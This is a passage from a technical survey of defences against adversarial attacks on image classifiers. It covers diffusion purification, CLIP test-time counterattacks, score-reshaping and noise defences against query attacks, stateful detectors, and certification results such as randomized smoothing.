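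In its original results, DiffPure appeared to outperform adversarial training. It raised an ordinary classifier's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 70.64% with the 8/255 budget. Its advantage over adversarial training was up to 5.44 points on CIFAR-10, up to 7.68 on ImageNet, and up to 36 against kinds of attack not used in training.

Purification is unusually hard to test because its output is random and a white-box attacker must compute gradients through many denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) pointed out that the usual attacks were often designed for adversarially trained models and might not be the most effective against purification. They recommended PGD with EoT, and *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) cites their finding that AutoAttack may not measure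 such defences well.

*DiffAttack* (2023) used a stronger attack to reduce DiffPure's CIFAR-10 accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%. Without a purifier, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture, one of those used in TETRA's tests, scores 60.77% at that budget. *ADBM* (2024) also found the earlier adaptive tests insufficient. Its attack computes the full gradient, recalculating intermediate results to save memory, and averages over many random draws. More steps or draws did not make the attack more successful. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the earlier robustness gains as overestimated.

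These figures are for purifiers in front of ordinary classifiers. No comparable adaptive test seems to exist for a purifier in front of a strong adversarially trained classifier, so Δ is unknown for that combination.

Combining purification with adversarial training might improve robustness. If purification weakens a perturbation without removing it, a robust classifier is more likely than an ordinary one to withstand what remains. The classifier might also benefit from DiffPure's apparent advantage against unfamiliar kinds of attack.

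However, the purifier redraws every image, including those the classifier would have labelled correctly. *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025) found that placing a pre-trained diffusion model in front of a classifier can harm it in ways that clean accuracy does not reveal. Classifiers usually train on varied images, such as ones with altered colours, while the diffusion model has learned a different range, so it may change an unusual image that the classifier could already handle. In the most comparable test under adaptive attack, PixelDefend, an older generative purifier, did not make an adversarially trained classifier more robust.

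The training data for many of the best robust classifiers already includes images generated by a diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also uses the diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal, and reports consistent improvements on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with no extra computation at inference. This method requires training, so it is not an option for someone who has only a finished classifier.

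DiffPure is data-free only in that the defender does not handle the classifier's training data. Its diffusion model must still have been trained on similar images. In one of the CeTaD experiments, DiffPure gave almost no protection when its diffusion model was poorly matched to the data. Denoising is also used separately in defences with provable guarantees.

### Test-time defences for CLIP

Many training-free defences are designed for CLIP because retraining such a large model is expensive. To classify an image, CLIP turns the image and phrases such as "a photo of a dog" into lists of numbers called embeddings, then picks the phrase whose embedding is most similar to the image's. An attacker can therefore change the label by shifting the image's embedding.

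*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* proposes a test-time counterattack (TTC), which changes the received image to push its embedding away from where it started. If an attack has moved the embedding to a misleading position, this may restore the right label. The method uses only CLIP's image encoder and needs no labels or training. Clean images don't need this correction, so the method also needs a way to determine when to apply it.

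Later methods refine how the counterattack works or when it applies. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) guides the counterattack with several views of the image. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) adds weak noise and then strong noise to the image, and measures how far the embedding drifts each time. The relative increase in drift determines how strongly to correct the image. The method also uses this increase, along with a measure of how unstable the prediction is, to decide whether to intervene. It calibrates the mapping from drift to correction strength once and keeps it fixed across datasets and budgets. *ReACT-CLIP* reports substantial gains on 12 datasets and on ImageNet, with clean accuracy largely preserved.

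Researchers usually test these defences statically, running the attack on CLIP without any defence and assuming the attacker does not know that one exists. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) describes this as the standard white-box setting. It is realistic for attackers who download the public model and prepare their images on it, but *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) acknowledges that existing test-time defences remain vulnerable to attacks designed around them. The tailored attacks on TTC and ATAC mentioned earlier are further evidence of this.

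For CLIP, the closest equivalent of an adversarially trained base model is a version fine-tuned on adversarial images. TeCoA does this fine-tuning, and PMG-AFT adds two loss terms that use the original CLIP as a guide. The resulting robustness carries over to new datasets without further training.

TTC can run on an adversarially fine-tuned model, but the two defences may partly work against each other. TTC relies on small changes to the image moving its embedding a long way, and adversarial fine-tuning makes the model less sensitive to such changes. A counterattack of the same size should therefore have less effect, although there are also fewer successful attacks to undo.

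### Gains over the base models

The table shows one adversarially trained base model for each add-on and dataset. The L∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Each cell gives the base model's accuracy, then the stack's. The base models differ, so only the changes in accuracy are comparable across add-ons. For Robust Feature Inference on CIFAR-10, the stack's robust accuracy is the lower FAB result.

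| Add-on | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TETRA | CIFAR-10 | 91.09 → 88.18% | 65.88 → 72.02% | Static: AutoAttack on the base model |
| FETRA | CIFAR-100 | 69.15 → 62.47% | 36.90 → 46.09% | Static: AutoAttack on the base model |
| FETRA | ImageNet | 68.41 → 60.44% | 37.80 → 48.44% | Static: AutoAttack on the base model |
| Robust Feature Inference | CIFAR-10 | 89.69 → 89.60% | 59.53 → 60.21% | FAB on the modified network |
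| Robust Feature Inference | CIFAR-100 | 63.66 → 63.01% | 31.08 → 31.29% | AutoAttack on the modified network |
| Interpretability-Guided Defense | CIFAR-10 | 88.71 → 88.61% | 57.72 → 59.41% | Worst of nine, three of them on the full defence |
| Interpretability-Guided Defense | CIFAR-100 | 65.45 → 65.37% | 27.64 → 28.54% | Worst of nine, three of them on the full defence |
| Interpretability-Guided Defense | ImageNet | 64.10 → 64.10% | 34.62 → 35.48% | Worst of nine, three of them on the full defence |
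| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10 | 93.27 → 95.19% | 71.07 → 69.71% | AutoAttack adapted to the mixture |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | 75.22 → 83.08% | 42.67 → 41.80% | AutoAttack adapted to the mixture |
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 78.92 → 81.48% | 59.56 → 58.50% | AutoAttack adapted to the mixture |

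## Tests with attackers who can only query the model

Most of the tests so far gave the attacker the model's weights and set no limit on effort. A query-only attacker, such as someone targeting a classifier through a web service, can't see the weights, and each query takes time or money and may attract attention. An add-on that removes no adversarial examples can still protect such a service if finding one takes too many queries.

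Accuracy after a fixed number of queries per image is the useful measure here. The combined effect Δ still has the same meaning as long as every system is tested with the same attack and the same number of queries.

### Searching with scores or labels

A score-based attacker sees the model's score for every class and tracks the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival:

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} f_k(x)$$

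The attack succeeds when the margin falls below zero. Square Attack changes a random square of the image, submits the result and keeps the change if the margin has fallen. Other methods, such as NES, estimate a gradient from the differences in margin between nearby images. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, ran Square Attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the 8/255 budget. Accuracy fell from 94.78% to 39.38% within 100 queries per image, and to 0.09% within 2,500.

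A label-only attacker sees only the predicted class. A typical attack picks a direction, uses binary search to find how far the image must move before its label changes, and then searches for a direction with a shorter distance. This usually takes thousands of queries.

Adversarial training already helps against both kinds of attacker. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested robust ImageNet models with a perturbation budget of 4/255. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on about 16% of images and the label-only attack SignFlip on about 4%, compared with 44% for AutoAttack. On the strongest model tested, the rates were about 9%, 2% and 26%. An added defence therefore has less room to reduce attack success on a robust model than on an ordinary one.

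### Reshaping the scores

Chen, Huang and colleagues designed an output step, Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), that misleads the search without changing the label. It divides the possible margins between the top two raw scores into intervals of width τ and reverses the order within each one. If *m* is the true margin, the basic version aims to show

$$m' = 2a - m, \qquad a = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{m}{\tau} \right\rfloor + \frac{1}{2}\right)\tau$$

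where *a* is the centre of the interval. With τ = 6, the first interval has its centre at 3. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 5 to 4 sees it rise from 1 to 2, so Square Attack discards a change that was in fact progress. Only a step large enough to reach the next interval down looks like an improvement. AAA also adjusts the model's stated confidence to match more closely how often it is right, and the whole procedure adds about 0.15 milliseconds per image.

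On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, AAA raised accuracy after 2,500 queries from 67.44% to 80.13%. A second robust network improved from 69.67% to 82.92%. These look like large gains from stacking, but AAA did even better on an ordinary network in several of the same tests:

| Square Attack, 2,500 queries | Adversarial training alone | AAA alone | Both | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 67.44% | 80.59% | 80.13% | −0.46 |
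| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255, targeted | 82.72% | 91.62% | 86.13% | −5.49 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 78.97% | 92.63% | 84.31% | −8.32 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 2.5 | 25.19% | 63.46% | 73.72% | +10.26 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 51.12% | 62.51% | 59.73% | −2.78 |

When AAA stops nearly every search, accuracy under attack stays close to clean accuracy, which adversarial training lowers from 94.84% to 87.02% on CIFAR-10. Combining the two gives higher accuracy under attack than either defence alone only at the very large L2 budget, where many attacks succeed against AAA alone. Chen, Huang and colleagues call the combination feasible but not necessary.

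The attacker in all these tests knew nothing about AAA. One who knows about it can search in the opposite direction, which lowered accuracy from 81.36% to 57.31% in tests with 100 queries on the ordinary network. Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore offer a second version that replaces the reversed intervals with a sine wave. This version kept 76.41% accuracy under the same search. They did not repeat these adaptive tests on the adversarially trained networks.

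Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found a simple way past both versions. Their attack lowers the displayed margin until 23 attempts in a row bring no improvement, then switches to raising it, and keeps alternating. They propose a replacement, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), which is meant to confuse searches in either direction. DLD cuts each interval into narrow stripes and alternates between two formulas. For an interval that starts at *b*, it displays one of

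$$m'_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(m-b), \qquad m'_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h(m-b)$$

With τ = 6 and *h* = 0.3, a true margin of 4 appears as 4.6 in a "high" stripe and 0.6 in a "low" one. As the attack progresses, the displayed margin falls in the high stripes and rises in the low ones. An attacker who follows falling margins soon lands in a low stripe, where every further improvement within that interval looks like a setback.

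Fu and colleagues tested the defences on three ordinary ImageNet models with four versions of Square Attack, allowing perturbations of up to 0.05 (about 13/255) and up to 2,500 queries. The table gives accuracy for a WideResNet-50 on images it classifies correctly when they are clean.

| Search method | No defence | AAA, basic | AAA, sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
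| Alternating direction | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepting worse images at a fixed rate | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD's worst result, 60.9%, is far better than AAA's, but it comes from an attack that is a poor test of DLD. The attack, simulated annealing, accepts worse images less and less often as the search goes on, and it left even the undefended model with 58.1%.

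The formulas make a better attack possible. Within an interval, the high formula always gives values above *b* + *hτ* and the low formula always gives values below it. In the example, *b* + *hτ* is 1.8. A displayed margin of 4.6 must therefore come from a high stripe, so the true margin is (4.6 − 1.8) / 0.7 = 4. A displayed margin of 0.6 must come from a low stripe, which gives (1.8 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 4 again. An attacker who knows τ and *h* can recover the true margin from every answer and run the standard attack as if DLD were absent, so DLD's protection seems to depend on keeping τ and *h* secret. None of the four search methods recovers the true margin this way. Fu and colleagues prove that the standard search almost always fails against a randomised version of DLD, even with unlimited queries, but they assume that the attacker treats the displayed margins as the true ones.

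Fu and colleagues did not test DLD on an adversarially trained model, so its combined effect is unknown.

### Adding small random noise

Another defence adds fresh random noise to every image before classifying it. A white-box attacker can easily average out the noise over many runs, but a query-only attacker must use a query for each run.

In *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, Byun, Go and Kim (2021) found that on CIFAR-10, input noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, made the margin between class probabilities vary with a standard deviation of about 0.04. Suppose an attacker's step lowers the true margin by 0.02. The attacker compares two answers with independent noise, so their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.057. If the noise in the margin is roughly normal, the attacker wrongly concludes that the step failed about 36% of the time.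 Averaging ten answers per image lowers the error rate to about 13% but takes ten times as many queries.

Noise disturbs label-only attacks too, because they work close to the decision boundary. In the tests by Byun and colleagues, noise of 0.01 changed the label of about 25% of the images that attackers submitted, but only 2% of clean images. The label-only attack HopSkipJump succeeded on 22.7% of CIFAR-10 images after 10,000 queries, down from 89.2% without noise. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An attacker who sent each image 20 times and took the most common label succeeded on 46.6% of images, but needed 200,000 queries.

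Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, found that how much the defence slows an attack depends on the size of the defender's noise relative to the attacker's steps. An attacker can respond with larger steps, and NES almost always succeeded against noise of 0.01 when its steps were also 0.01. But very large steps give poor gradient estimates, so the defender benefits from adding as much noise as the classifier can tolerate.

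One reason to combine noise with adversarial training is that robust models lose less accuracy when their inputs are noisy. Qin and colleagues could therefore raise the noise from 0.02 to 0.05. Clean accuracy fell from 89.48% to 87.40% on CIFAR-10 and from 61.60% to 58.15% on ImageNet.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to activations inside the network rather than to the image. For the same loss of clean accuracy, noise in deeper layers confuses the attacker more. On one ordinary CIFAR-10 network, with clean accuracy reduced by about two points, accuracy after 10,000 Square Attack queries was 58.4% with noise in the activations and 27.1% with noise in the image.

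Both groups tested noise combined with adversarial training. In the table, Qin and colleagues' figures are the share of attacks that failed, and Nguyen and colleagues' figures are accuracy under attack.

| Test with Square Attack | Adversarial training alone | Noise alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 10,000 queries | 49.9% | 11.6% | 73.0% |
| Qin and colleagues, ImageNet, 10,000 queries | 15.9% | 10.1% | 38.6% |
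| Nguyen and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries | 32.5% | 37.6% | 77.8% |

The gains of about 23 points that Qin and colleagues report are more convincing. They let the attacker average one, five or ten answers and adjust the step size, and kept whichever setting worked best. They also fine-tuned an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on noisy images to tolerate noise of 0.05. Only 37.8% of attacks on that network failed, so noise tolerance alone does not explain the stack's advantage.

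The 40-point gain in the last row is less certain because Nguyen and colleagues did not test that stack against an attacker who averages the model's answers. Averaging made attacks much more effective in their tests on ordinary networks. On a ResNet-50, an attacker who averaged ten answers and used 10,000 queries reduced accuracy from 54.5% to 21.1%. Even with the original 1,000 queries, averaging reduced it to 37.3%.

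Noise slows the search but does not remove adversarial examples, so all these gains would shrink for an attacker with more queries.

### Detecting runs of similar queries

The detectors described earlier judge each image by itself. An operator can also look at the sequence of queries, because a search for an adversarial example produces long runs of nearly identical images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed the first detector of this kind, which converts each query into a short list of numbers, stores the list, and raises an alarm when a new query is too close to several earlier ones. The paper also introduced query blinding, a type of attack designed to evade such detectors.

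*Blacklight* (2020) describes a faster system that compares compact fingerprints of the images. It criticises the earlier detector for clearing its memory after each alarm, which helps a persistent attacker with several accounts. Qin and colleagues point out that storage is a problem for any such system because an attacker can spread queries over a long period.

Later work found that these detectors are easier to evade than they first seemed. The title of *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) states its conclusion, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports evading Blacklight with a modified label-only attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) tries to make evasion harder by linking each query to the most similar earlier one and examining the resulting graph. It reports strong protection even against adaptive attackers.

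False alarms limit how strict the operator can be. Successive stills from a security camera, for example, are as similar as the queries in an attack. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derived upper limits on the detection rate that a broad class of these systems can reach at a given false positive rate.

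There seems to be no standard test of these detectors on adversarially trained classifiers. In principle, the two should combine well, because a detector that uses only the queries works the same way with any classifier.

Figures from Chen, Huang and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the benefit of combining detection with adversarial training. If a detector always stopped Square Attack after 100 queries and never raised a false alarm, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network would keep 39.38% accuracy and the adversarially trained one 78.30%. Without a detector, the adversarially trained network has 67.44% accuracy after 2,500 queries, so the combination would gain about 11 points over adversarial training alone. An attacker who could continue from a second account would erase some of that gain.

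### Attacks that do not need the scores or the search

Neither score reshaping nor the anti-adversary layer protects against label-only attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues ran SignFlip on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 20.5% without a defence, 20.4% with AAA, a score-reshaping defence, and 85.5% with noise added to the image. Chen, Huang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but consider label-only attacks too slow to matter much. In their test, one such attack had no effect on an undefended network after 2,500 queries at an L2 budget of 0.5.

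Transferred attacks are a more general problem. The attacker prepares an adversarial image on their own model and submits it once, so there is no search to mislead and no run of similar queries to detect. Adversarial training does help. In the tests by Djilani and colleagues, images prepared on ordinary models fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 less than 3% of the time.

Attackers can succeed more often by preparing the images on a robust model, such as one from RobustBench. Against the strongest model in that study, this raised the success rate of one transfer attack from 0.53% to 8.16%. The success rate of BASES, which uses queries to adjust the weight it gives each of its own models, rose from 1.26% to 12.55%.

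Adding an ordinary classifier to a robust one can make attacks transfer more easily. MixedNUTS ranked second among the nine models by AutoAttack score, yet several transfer attacks fooled it more often than much simpler adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the ordinary classifier causes this, because it resembles the models attackers usually use to prepare their images.

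Some attacks use both transfer and queries. Byun and colleagues tested Subspace Attack, which takes promising directions from the attacker's own models and refines them with queries. After 20,000 queries per image on ImageNet, it succeeded on 81.6% of images against adversarial training alone, 61.2% against noise alone and 42.4% against both. These rates include images that the model misclassified before the attack, which were 26% of the total for the adversarially trained model. The attack did not average repeated answers, so the combination's lead of almost 19 points over noise alone would probably be smaller against an attacker who knows about the noise.

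## What has been proved about combined defences

Testing a stack of defences with attacks can only lower the estimate of its robustness. A proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness or set an upper limit on what a combination can achieve, and it also covers attacks not yet invented. Few proofs deal specifically with stacks, but several general results apply to them, and some follow directly from the definitions.

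### Rejecting inputs and changing them

Consider a detector that can only reject. Whenever it accepts an image, the system returns the base model's label. Every wrong label from the stack is therefore one that the base model *f* would have given anyway, so even a bad detector adds no errors of this kind. The only possible loss comes from clean images that it wrongly flags. With a false positive rate of *p*,

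$$\mathrm{RA}(S) \ge \mathrm{RA}(f) - p$$

because an image on which *f* is robust drops out of the count only if the detector flags the clean version. A useless detector with a 5% false positive rate would cost the leading CIFAR-10 model at most five of its 73.71 points.

This guarantee counts a rejection under attack as a success. If the operator needs an answer and counts rejections as failures, the detector cannot improve the score, because it never corrects the base model's wrong labels.

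A defence that changes the input has no such guarantee. AID-purifier, for example, made its base model less robust. A detector that triggers a correction, as DAD's does, also lacks the guarantee, because flagging an input changes its label instead of withholding it.

Something can still be proved if the preprocessor does not stretch distances too much. A function has Lipschitz constant *K* if its output never moves more than *K* times as far as its input. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, build provably robust networks from the rule that these constants multiply when functions are chained:

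$$\mathrm{Lip}(f \circ g) \le \mathrm{Lip}(f)\,\mathrm{Lip}(g)$$

The same rule covers a preprocessor *g* placed in front of a finished network *f*. If *g* increases distances by at most a factor of *K*, and *f* provably keeps its label for every change to *g*(*x*) up to a distance *R*, then the combined system keeps its label for every change to *x* up to *R*/*K*. A 2 × 2 median filter can double Euclidean distances, so it halves the guaranteed radius. With rounding, a tiny change can push a pixel to the next level, so no finite *K* exists and the rule gives no guarantee.

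### Several detectors at once

If two detectors each miss 20% of adversarial images, the share that both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. It is 4% (20% of 20%) only if their misses are independent. In the transfer tests of *Adversarial Example Defenses*, about half of the images made to fool one of two CIFAR-10 detectors also fooled the other.

Even independence on a fixed set of images would not be enough. The 20% is an average over the images one attack produced, whereas robust accuracy depends on whether any image within the budget gets past both detectors. Suppose each candidate image has a 4% chance of doing so, independently of the others. An attacker who tries 50 candidates succeeds with probability 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%, and one who tries 100 succeeds with probability about 98%. A white-box attacker can run these trials privately, and can search far more efficiently by following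 gradients than by guessing.

Detectors trained together can still miss the same attacks. Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, trained networks with several extra output classes reserved for adversarial images, an alternative to adding a detector after training. Without an extra training term to balance these classes, the networks sent all adversarial images to a small fraction of them. Adding the term raised provable robust accuracy by more than 5% on CIFAR-10 and 2% on MNIST, compared with a single detection class.

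False alarms are easier to predict. If three detectors each have a false positive rate of 5% and any one of them can reject an input, together they flag between 5% of ordinary inputs (if they all flag the same ones) and 15% (if no two flag the same one). Nobody chooses ordinary inputs to trigger alarms, so the operator can measure the combined rate on a sample.

To guarantee a total false alarm rate of at most 5%, the operator would have to limit each detector to about 1.7%, which lets more attacks through. Rejecting an input only when all three detectors flag it also keeps false alarms at or below 5%, with each detector limited to 5%, but an attacker then only has to fool one of them.

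### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

How much could even the best detector add? Tramèr answered this with a theorem about any system that returns either a label or a rejection, which includes a stack with any number of parts. If the system has a certain robust accuracy at distance ε, one can construct a classifier that never rejects and has at least the same robust accuracy at distance ε/2. On a received image *x′*, the classifier works as follows:

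1. It runs the stack on *x′* and returns the label if the stack accepts.
2. If the stack rejects, it searches all images within ε/2 of *x′* for one that the stack accepts, and returns that image's label. If there is none, it guesses.

Suppose the stack is robust up to ε on a clean image *x*, and an attacker moves *x* by at most ε/2 to *x′*. The search always finds an accepted image, because *x* itself is within range and the stack accepts it. Any accepted image it finds is within ε/2 of *x′*, and therefore within ε of *x*, so the stack labels it correctly.

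The argument comes from error-correcting codes. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Tramèr also proved the converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a system that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. The system's clean accuracy may fall as low as the classifier's robust accuracy. Detection and classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two in distance and the computing time.

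The construction would take too long to run, since nobody can search such a region exhaustively for a neural network. Tramèr uses it to check claims about detectors. It needs no training data beyond what the detector already used, and robust classification seems to be limited more by data than by computation. Adversarially trained networks can already label every attacked training image in CIFAR-10 correctly, but do much worse on new images. A detector's results are therefore suspect if they imply a far better classifier than any known one, even if that classifier would be impossibly slow.

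One of Tramèr's examples is feature squeezing on ImageNet. Adding up false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors, he found that the results of Xu and colleagues amount to a robust accuracy of at least 67% at an L2 budget of 1.0. This implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, where the adversarially trained model he used for comparison reached 54%. The detector was tested with attacks that ignored it, which probably explains the higher figure.

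Of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier more robust than the best ones he could find. Some of the gaps were very large, even for detectors that had been tested with adaptive attacks. For example, Raghuram and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 detector with adaptive attacks at an L2 budget of 4.0. With 5% classification errors, up to 19% missed attacks and up to 20% false positives, the detector's robust accuracy would be at least 56%. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10% at half that budget.

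The check also applies to later systems. RADAR's reported robust accuracy of 99.8% at 8/255 is doubtful because it would imply that a classifier can reach 99.8% at 4/255, which is higher than the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on clean images. The 2026 verifier's robust accuracy of roughly 40% does not raise this doubt.

The theorem does not rule out gains from detectors. The leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy at 4/255 should lie between its 73.71% at 8/255 and its clean accuracy of 93.68%. A stack with a detector could match that 4/255 accuracy at 8/255 without implying a breakthrough in classification.

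The proof requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of neighbouring pixels changed, does not obey. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, add that the result does not carry over to a setting where attackers may submit any input and both sides have limited computing power.

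For that setting, they prove that every learnable classification task has either a defence that withstands every attacker with only about the square root of the defender's computing power, or an attack that fools every defender with only about the square root of the attacker's. A defence here consists of a model and a rule for flagging inputs. The one in the proof itself combines two flagging rules and tosses a private coin to choose between them. One rule flags whatever a second defender flags, and the other flags inputs on which the model and the second defender disagree. The theorem does not determine which of the two cases holds for recognising photographs.

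### Certificates from random noise

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system labels correctly and for which a proof rules out every harmful change up to a stated size. It is a lower bound on the system's true robust accuracy, unlike a figure measured with attacks.

The most widely applicable way to obtain such proofs for large networks is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, run the base classifier on every noisy copy, and return the most common label. Let *p_A* be the probability of that label and *p_B* the probability of the runner-up. No change with an L2 norm below

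$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 because a normal variable stays below 1.28 standard deviations 90% of the time. With σ = 0.25, *p_A* = 0.9 and *p_B* = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. If the vote is 99% to 1%, it grows to 0.58.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two classes. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible base classifier is one whose boundary is a flat surface at right angles to δ. In that case, the winning label's probability falls to

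$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example above, a change of 0.2 can lower the vote from 90% to about 68%, and it takes a change of 0.32 to bring it down to 50%.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies whether the base is an adversarially trained network, a network with a preprocessor, or a longer chain of defences. Adding a part changes the votes, and therefore the radius, but the formula stays valid.

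However, the noise has to be added before any preprocessing. If a preprocessor acts first, the certificate covers changes to the preprocessor's output, not to the image the attacker submits. For example, an operator can round the colours of the noisy copies and keep the guarantee, but would lose it by rounding the image's colours before adding noise.

Nobody can compute *p_A* exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of each image to pick the label and another 100,000 to bound its probability, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one GPU.

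With that many copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 0.95 for σ = 0.25. The much weaker noise that Qin and colleagues used against query-only attackers (σ = 0.05) could certify a radius of at most 0.19. Larger radii need more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

Everyday predictions need fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds. The system abstained on 12% of clean images because the vote was too close, but this fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can force abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, so in practice a smoothed classifier behaves like a system with a detector.

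Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0.

These radii are small compared with the usual L∞ budgets. An L2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers every L∞ change up to about 2.3/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, but only up to about 0.33/255 on a 224 × 224 ImageNet image. Certified accuracies at such radii are therefore not comparable with the robust accuracies at 8/255 given elsewhere.

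### Smoothing a finished classifier

Ordinary classifiers are inaccurate on very noisy inputs, so smoothing them directly gives almost no guarantee. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) puts a denoiser in front of the classifier. The system adds random noise to many copies of the input, denoises and classifies each one, and takes a majority vote. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. The denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise, which is much easier than removing an attacker's perturbation.

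On ImageNet, a pre-trained ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% at a radius of 0.5 without a denoiser and 33% with one. Training this denoiser required gradients through the classifier. A denoiser trained using other classifiers as stand-ins gave 31%, so the method also works for someone who can only query the model. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52%.

The stack provably improves on the undefended model. Its robust accuracy at this budget is at least 33%, while attacks already reduce ordinary classifiers to almost 0%, and a better attack could only lower the second figure.

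Denoised smoothing needs images to train its denoiser. The simplest denoiser learns to reconstruct clean images from noisy ones, which requires no labels. The better version also learns to preserve the label that the classifier gives the clean image. Each noise level requires its own denoiser. For the ResNet-50, training took about 9 hours on four GPUs, plus 42 hours of fine-tuning.

Salman and colleagues also certified four commercial image-recognition services, run by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, without knowing anything about the underlying models. To limit the cost, they used 100 test images and 100 noisy copies of each. At a 0.1% error rate and σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote of 100 copies certifies a radius of only 0.375, and the user must pay for 100 queries to classify one image.

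Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the training step by using a diffusion model that someone else had already trained. To match noise of size σ to the formula that DiffPure uses for mixing image and noise, the defender finds the value of *a* where

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-a}{a}$$

and scales the noisy image by √*a*. For σ = 0.25, *a* is about 0.94. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step. The usual sequence of many small steps was slower and also gave lower accuracy, probably because each step adds fresh noise and destroys some information about the original.

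With a strong off-the-shelf classifier, the method reached 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At a radius of 3.0, the method reached 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for an earlier, specially trained model.

"For free" refers to training. The two ImageNet networks have 552 million and 305 million parameters, and they were trained on more data than the models they were compared with. Inference is also slow. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that denoising the 10,000 noisy copies needed to certify one ImageNet image took 553 seconds, and classifying them with a ResNet-50 took 11 more.

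The result also changes the outcome of Tramèr's check on feature squeezing. The detector's figures implied a classifier with 67% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5, and a classifier with 71.1% certified accuracy now exists. This check alone no longer makes the detector's claim look impossible, but the small-scale attacks described earlier are still a good reason to doubt it.

### Adding a rejection rule to a certificate

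Certification makes the converse of Tramèr's theorem usable. The system can compute a certified radius for each image it receives and reject the image if that radius is below ε/2, instead of searching nearby for an image with a different label.

If a clean image *x* and an accepted attack *x′* are within ε of each other and both have certificates for ε/2, the point halfway between them is in both certified regions. That point has only one label, so *x* and *x′* must have the same label.

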